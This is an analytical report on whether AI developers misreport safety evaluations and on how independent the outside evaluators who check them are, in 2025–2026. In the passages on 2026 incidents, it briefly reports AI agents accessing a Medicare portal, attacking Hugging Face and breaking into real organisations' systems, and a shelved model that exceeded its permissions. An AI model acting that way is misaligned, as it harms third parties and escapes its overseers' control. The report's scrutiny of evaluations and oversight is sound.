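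In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the pledge with public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It kept a promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions to the policy by the end of May.

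Karnofsky expects reports to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion has fewer consequences for the company. Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments and the public, whereas a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway may attract little attention. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, critics called the change a broken promise. One complained that others had ignored how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a share sale.

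The disagreement is partly about what happens after an honest report. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company with a strict policy admits 30% of its threshold crossings and a company with a mild policy admits 90%. If every admission under the strict policy leads to a pause that prevents the harm, that policy prevents 30% of the harm. If each admission under the mild policy leads others to prevent only a fifth of the harm, that policy prevents 18%. But if the strict company would pause after only one in five admissions, its policy prevents just 6%, which is why people who doubted the old pledge find the new policy easier to accept.

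Anthropic's new policy still gives the company reasons to prefer some conclusions over others. It requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version, and people inside the company decide whether a report meets those conditions. The company also promises to delay when it has a clear lead, which gives it a reason to find that a competitor is close behind. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate.

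Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. He credits this mainly to an achievable public goal that the leadership supported, not to the threat of a pause. If he is right, a milder policy could still produce good safeguards, as long as the company keeps setting itself difficult goals.

### How the incentives differ from those in aid

False claims about a model's dangers are harder to catch than false claims about its skill, which customers can test by using the model. A donor to a vaccination project rarely sees whether it worked, but a mother normally knows whether a nurse vaccinated her child. Many AI dangers can't be observed by anyone until something goes wrong. If a careless developer's model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster each year, the developer's record would usually look as good as a careful one's.

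Unlike aid recipients, many people at risk from an AI model can vote in the country where its developer works, so they have some influence if they learn about the danger.

Some AI tests are much easier to repeat than a vaccination survey. Once a model is on sale, an outsider can ask it the same questions within minutes. But the public version may refuse questions that a model without safeguards would answer, and a developer may have more capable models that only its staff can use. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed OpenAI to provide a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. A finding can also become misleading within weeks because the developer keeps changing the model.

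Publishing the test questions would make checks easier, but developers could then train their models on them. Dave and colleagues simulated this trade-off on a computer with six invented developers. Keeping the questions and their weights private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence about real companies.

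An AI developer has much more to lose from a public failure than Oxfam did from its scandal. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports estimates that Anthropic could be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. A company that valuable can pay a penalty that would ruin a charity, so ordinary failures should be easier to deter. But Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could insure against. It can't lose more than it owns, so its own losses may be a poor guide to how careful it should be.

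Competition also makes the timing of a bad result more important. An aid evaluation usually comes after the agency has spent much of the money, while a developer often runs safety tests between finishing a model and launching it, so longer testing gives competitors more time to catch up. According to Financial Express, Anthropic told investors that its success depended largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing.

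Bad news is especially expensive for a developer that is about to sell shares. Media reports suggested that Anthropic's shares could begin trading in the week before Thanksgiving in 2026. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a safety result that lowered the price by 1% would cost the owners $15 billion on paper. If the result came out after the sale, the new shareholders would bear part of the loss. But they could sue if the company had hidden a known danger, so a share sale gives a developer reasons both to disclose known risks and to delay finding new ones.

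## Is there evidence that AI developers misreport safety evaluations?

Outsiders have found that some AI developers' safety reports contain conclusions the tests don't support, and that developers have published some reports late or not at all. They have found much less evidence that a developer knew its report was misleading, and no proven case of a developer inventing a safety result.

### Conclusions that the tests don't support

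*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety, mostly accepted the companies' scores. He criticized the companies for rarely explaining why those scores meant a model was safe, or what score would have changed their minds.

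OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that the test was nearly too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, and Stein-Perlman found no explanation of how it reached that conclusion. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so the conclusion may have been right, but readers had to take OpenAI's word for it.

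He found similar gaps in the tests of hacking ability. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks, but gave no score. The earlier model had already passed two of the three. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking to suggest that they were safe, but the company didn't publish the score at which it would have started to worry.

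Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models' abilities through weak elicitation. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at a similar test and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

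These gaps are evidence of evaluation bias, but not yet of misreporting. The best hints that a company knew about the problem come from Anthropic's earlier statements. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each AI research task, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily, but it later gave them only one. It also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored too high on one biology test for the test to rule out danger any longer. When it reported the same test for Claude 4, it left out this warning and wrote only that the models were below the threshold.

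Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, and Stein-Perlman acknowledges that some of the practices he criticises could be justified. He also calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic check. His analysis therefore shows that particular conclusions lacked support, but not how often this happens.

### Details missing from safety reports

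Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the biology and chemistry tests more systematically. They compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge such tests. Usually two of them assessed each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

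Eight of the 23 criteria were met in full by at least one company, another eight were met in part, and seven were not met by any company. All three companies left out a sample question and a full account of their elicitation, and none stated what results would have led them to a different conclusion about the model's danger.

Two examples show how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on the rest. (On one test the comparison flatters the model, because the experts had answered a harder version.)

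In the other example, OpenAI tested o3 and an older model, o1, on questions about problems in virology laboratories. Each question had one right answer to choose, and both models scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, which is much harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so using the easier format was probably an honest error.

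Reed and colleagues studied only three reports from one spring, and chose companies that already disclosed more than most. They thought that reports were becoming more detailed. Several broader studies suggest that other developers publish less. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), language models scored the public documents for 50 AI models. Some leading developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, scored about 80%, but most developers scored below 60%. The documents lost more points for missing information about deceptive behaviour than for missing information about hallucinations or child safety.

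Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can run. Almost all had a model card, a short document describing the model, but a quarter of the models had no section or field about safety. Some cards warned only that a model might produce harmful content, without describing any test. More popular models did not have more thorough cards, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to disclose more.

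Developers have given some reasons for omitting information from their reports. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers published with new models, and interviewed some developers. The study covered harms such as bias, loss of privacy and pollution, but not weapons. Reporting on these harms was sparse, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. The developers interviewed gave such disclosure low priority unless it helped them sell the product or comply with a rule.

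A missing detail is weaker evidence of misreporting than an unsupported conclusion, because a developer may have a legitimate reason to withhold it. A sample question about a dangerous virus could help an attacker, and a description of the best prompts could help a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer with these concerns should show the details to an outsider, who could then publicly confirm that the tests were sound. Readers would also need to know about that outsider, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

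### Late reports and disputed promises

Some developers have released models without a safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card, and called the early version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Both explanations let the developer decide when its duty to report begins. Publishing a report late is different from falsifying it, but it leaves customers and regulators without the report in the weeks when they are deciding how to treat the model.

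A more serious complaint is that OpenAI broke its own rules. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

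According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

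Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the timing is awkward, because OpenAI clarified the rule in the report on the model that the rule would have affected. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work alone, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for that kind of work.

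The complaint remains an allegation, and California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. The two sides disagreed about what the framework required and what the substitute tests could prove, but nobody claimed that OpenAI had made up a score. The case also suggests that developers have an incentive to understate risk. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by rating its model "High", and if it had given a lower rating, the watchdog would have had no missing safeguards to point to.

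### Changing the rules without saying so

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. It may have good reasons to do so, but a report that a model is "below the threshold" is less informative if the threshold has changed without anyone noticing.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether readers could have learned what had changed from each developer's own account of the revision. Google DeepMind, for example, originally described its threshold for models that speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The change leaves more to the company's judgement, since under the old wording an outsider could have argued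 that a model that doubled the pace had crossed the threshold.

Across eight revisions that came with some explanation, Zhu counted 392 changes that mattered.

| Change to a commitment | Number | Not clearly identified by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 64% |

The last column includes changes that a developer mentioned only vaguely, for example by writing that it had made a group of requirements more flexible. Without these changes, the overall share falls from 64% to 30%. In seven of the eight revisions, the developer was less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

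Developers that document their work well are not always open about changes. xAI scored highly in *AI Transparency Atlas* but published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, which dropped its general pledge to pause. Its explanation of that revision did not mention that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

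Zhu's exact percentages are less certain than they look because Claude models did much of the coding, no other person checked it independently, and Claude's developer is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change clearly or vaguely. They still found that most changes weakened commitments and that developers left many of those changes unclear. There are no comparable figures for other industries, so 64% may be normal for documents of this kind.

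Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. The people who write such an explanation may just be proud of what they added. Either way, a regulator or investor who reads only the explanation won't see the changes.

### Picking the best score for a leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selective reporting comes from tests of how capable models are, rather than how safe they are. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that developers often advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it launched its Llama 4 models. The paper is by researchers at several universities and Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site.

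Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring version will score about 20 points above its true level on average, even though every vote is real. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead reflects a better model. New votes after the launch would gradually remove the part due to luck.

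The Meta model that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers assumed the score belonged to the model they could use. The organisation behind Chatbot Arena said it wasn't unfair if one developer chose to submit more models than another.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that large developers have picked favourable results to report when the rules allowed it and a better score helped their business. A developer could do the same with a safety test, by testing many versions of a model in private and reporting only the one that looked least dangerous, but the paper gives no evidence that anyone has done so.

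### Incidents that came out late

In 2026, developers also had to report what their models had done outside tests. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on its own) gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

From June to August, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring but not misreporting, unless the company had avoided looking. It then knew for at least ten days, and perhaps almost six weeks, before it told the government. Staff may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened. But the government had the most urgent need to know, and OpenAI could have sent it a short warning before finishing the investigation.

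Google confirmed intrusions by one of its Gemini models after the press had reported them, so it is impossible to tell whether Google would have disclosed them anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so it can't have been hiding their involvement when the news broke.

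Late disclosure means that regulators and customers kept relying on an earlier safety evaluation after the developer had learned something that might have changed their minds, though the delay does not make that evaluation false.

Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that incident can't have been the original reason for it. The inquiry doesn't show that any of the companies misreported anything.

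### Results published against a developer's interest

Developers have also published results that they had reason to hide. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber risk as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in its framework, which none of its earlier models had reached.

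Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests that its staff had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

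Outside pressure could explain some of this. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, when every developer could expect questions about its own tests. Staying silent would also have been risky for Anthropic, since the three organisations might have traced the intrusions themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of incidents, and another incident soon after the launch would have been very damaging.

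Pressure of this kind explains the ratings less well. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex months before the summer's incidents, and outsiders could hardly have proved that a lower rating was wrong. SB 53 had been in force for about a month by then, so the law may have made OpenAI more careful. But Anthropic decided to tighten its safeguards in May 2025, before both the law and the incidents, when its evidence about biological weapons was unclear.

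The two high ratings also did OpenAI fairly little harm. Two days after calling GPT-6 Astra "Critical", it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A model that is dangerous in the hands of hackers is also impressive. This fits the argument that developers find it easier to admit a danger when the admission doesn't stop a launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint because OpenAI gave up the income from a finished model, at least for a time.

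A developer's motive for disclosing a breach may matter less to a regulator than whether the pressure to disclose will last. The auditors in Gujarat also reported more truthfully once their income no longer depended on the factories and someone might repeat their readings. A developer that discloses a breach because it expects to be found out has still told the truth, but it may stop disclosing when attention moves elsewhere.

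### Has anyone invented a safety result?

Neither Stein-Perlman, Reed and colleagues nor Zhu accuses a developer of making up a safety score. The Midas Project's complaint was about missing safeguards, and the 2026 incidents were about what models did and when the companies disclosed it. These cases contain evidence of unsupported conclusions, omissions and delays, but no proven fabrication.

Few people are in a position to catch a false score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for AI models. For 98.2% of the model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. For 180 pairs, they could compare what developers and outsiders had disclosed about how they ran the test. They looked for basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the maximum length of an answer. On average, outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of these settings,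 and developers had disclosed none.

When several organisations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in about half the cases. Different settings can easily produce different scores, so these gaps don't show that anyone lied, but they would make an invented score hard to recognise. The collection covers tests of all kinds, and safety tests had the advantage that outsiders reported on them more often than on the rest.

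Fabricating results would also be an odd way for a developer to mislead. Dozens of employees may see the real result, and any of them could expose a false one. A developer can get the same reassuring number by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities or by choosing a favourable test, and it can defend either as a matter of judgement.

Stein-Perlman describes a case in which Meta tested one of its models for hacking ability and concluded that it wasn't dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that. The repeated tests revealed a large error in Meta's results, but the researchers would have needed Meta's internal records to learn whether anyone there had known about it.

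## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI developers?

An outsider with access to a developer's internal records might be able to tell an honest error from a deliberate one, but the developer usually decides who gets that access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices. The agreed terms determine how much those evaluators can find out and tell the public.

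### Who pays the evaluators

METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, does not charge developers for its assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it receives some non-cash benefit from the developers.

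METR relies on contributions for its income. CNBC (2026) reported that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands.

Transluce is also a non-profit. According to its *Governance*, it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that sets standards for their work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. If a developer became a big customer for Watcher, Apollo would have income to protect even when assessing that developer's models for free.

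Governments fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, so neither needs OpenAI's money, but both depend on the company's cooperation because they work with it under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The staff first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but later built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

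Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic said in September that it would embed staff from Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work directly. Anthropic defended this auditee-pays arrangement as a response to urgent need, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

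### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

Evaluators funded by donors still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. METR tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement, but it needs an invitation from OpenAI to test OpenAI's internal models. In the aid-agency model, an evaluator became more independent (a higher θ) as she gained other clients. METR can replace one donor with another, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's internal models.

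Suppose working inside a developer next year is worth $2 million to a non-profit evaluator, through the research it could publish and the donors this would attract. The evaluator thinks it has a 90% chance of being invited back if its report is mild and a 60% chance if it is harsh. Writing the harsh report instead of the mild one then costs it an expected $600,000, even though the developer has neither paid nor threatened it.

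Evaluators may also need permission to publish. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its gpt-oss models for danger, and OpenAI read METR's post before it came out. METR (2025) said it had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper. METR had compared this draft, which OpenAI considered confidential, with the published paper to show how the company had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its safety thresholds. Readers lost some evidence about whether OpenAI had followed the advice, but METR told them what kind of evidence was missing.

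The public can't always learn everything that outside evaluators find. The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial that the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a device that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary still revealed several serious flaws, so these terms did not force the evaluators to flatter OpenAI.

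For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator working on these terms can reach its own conclusions but may be unable to publish the evidence for them. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely see such contracts, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

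A developer can also be protected by the limited time evaluators have. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'.

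Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been close-knit and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge its models leniently, though one who left a developer in protest may be too harsh.

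Evaluators can also decline to reach a conclusion. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It recorded this in *Scheming research*, its public list of the models it has assessed, so readers can see that it did not clear the model.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

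Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game". He also thought auditors with a badge, a desk and Friday drinks would make friends with the people they were supposed to criticise. The project manager in the aid model could win over an evaluator in a few days, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend months with the staff. But Chiodo also said auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. The daily contact that makes evaluators fonder of staff also helps them learn more.

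Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- No AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise, who can explain where they disagree.
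- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board.
- They should have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- They should have the access of a senior employee who does similar work, and private conversations with staff.

A company could pay its evaluators a flat fee directly and still meet the first condition. The letter also lets companies make temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy and security, which Chiodo would not allow. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would get more work if companies accepted the letter, but would also face restrictions on their own business.

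OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but for other findings it mainly lets a company announce the solution together with the problem.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposed that evaluators try to prove specific safety claims true or false. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

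### The October dismissals

On 8 October, three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, posted a letter to the company's safety leadership. OpenAI had fired them the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI was really firing him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

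Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any and invited the company to put any specific concern in writing. Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. All three worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

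OpenAI first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The next day it added that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the full statement. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter that companies should keep their models' reasoning easy to monitor, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

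Outsiders can't check either account without evidence that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not saying more, and employers often have good reason to keep such matters private, but a false explanation would be just as hard to disprove. Even if all three broke the rules, colleagues who don't know which conversations were violations may avoid evaluators altogether, and an embedded evaluator depends on conversations with them to learn where to look.

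### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, approved employees |
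| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems |

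(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.)

OpenAI and the assessor set the limits of each project together. METR can choose its own priorities within the one training run, and may also test OpenAI's monitoring system if the two agree on the scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work on the training run is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two organisations plan to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect model release decisions.

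Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the company must be brought in before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer with a private concern must therefore first disclose it to OpenAI, which has just dismissed three people in a dispute over outside contacts.

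Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and report it. If it found no records and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Sceptical readers could then treat the refusal as bad news, but they still wouldn't know whether the missing fact was a small lapse or a serious one.

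OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The METR and Redwood researchers were not allowed to give such an explanation after their summer trial, so OpenAI's terms improved on this point.

thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed bad behaviour in a stronger internal one, Transluce could tell the company but not its customers.

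Goodfire's assessment looks least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. This seemed much like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company willing to refuse that much money may be hard to influence, but it is unusual for an evaluator to have to disclose that the developer it assesses has considered buying it.

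Critics argued that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where employees message one another. thezvi added that none of the four would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules, which he considered an embedded evaluator's main job. He still called the assessors good choices and welcomed the programme.

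OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The lack of a common standard explains why the terms differ between assessors. But the meaning of "employee-like access" is fairly clear even without a standard, and these projects fall short of it. When the first agreements end, it will be clearer whether OpenAI has broken its promise or only begun to keep it.

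### Bak-Coleman's objections

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. An evaluator that follows it fills in a checklist about its access, funding and conflicts of interest. The conditions include that the developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed possible conflicts. METR used the standard for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

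In late November 2026, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* questioned whether the Forum's members were independent at all. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thought the whole network might fail that test.

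People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He replied a few days later with a list of its gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

The checklist's first gap is that its employment question covers evaluators who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who recently did or hope to soon. METR could truthfully answer "No" even though an evaluator on its assessment of Anthropic, published shortly before the company's planned share sale, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before helping with a report that covered the company. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

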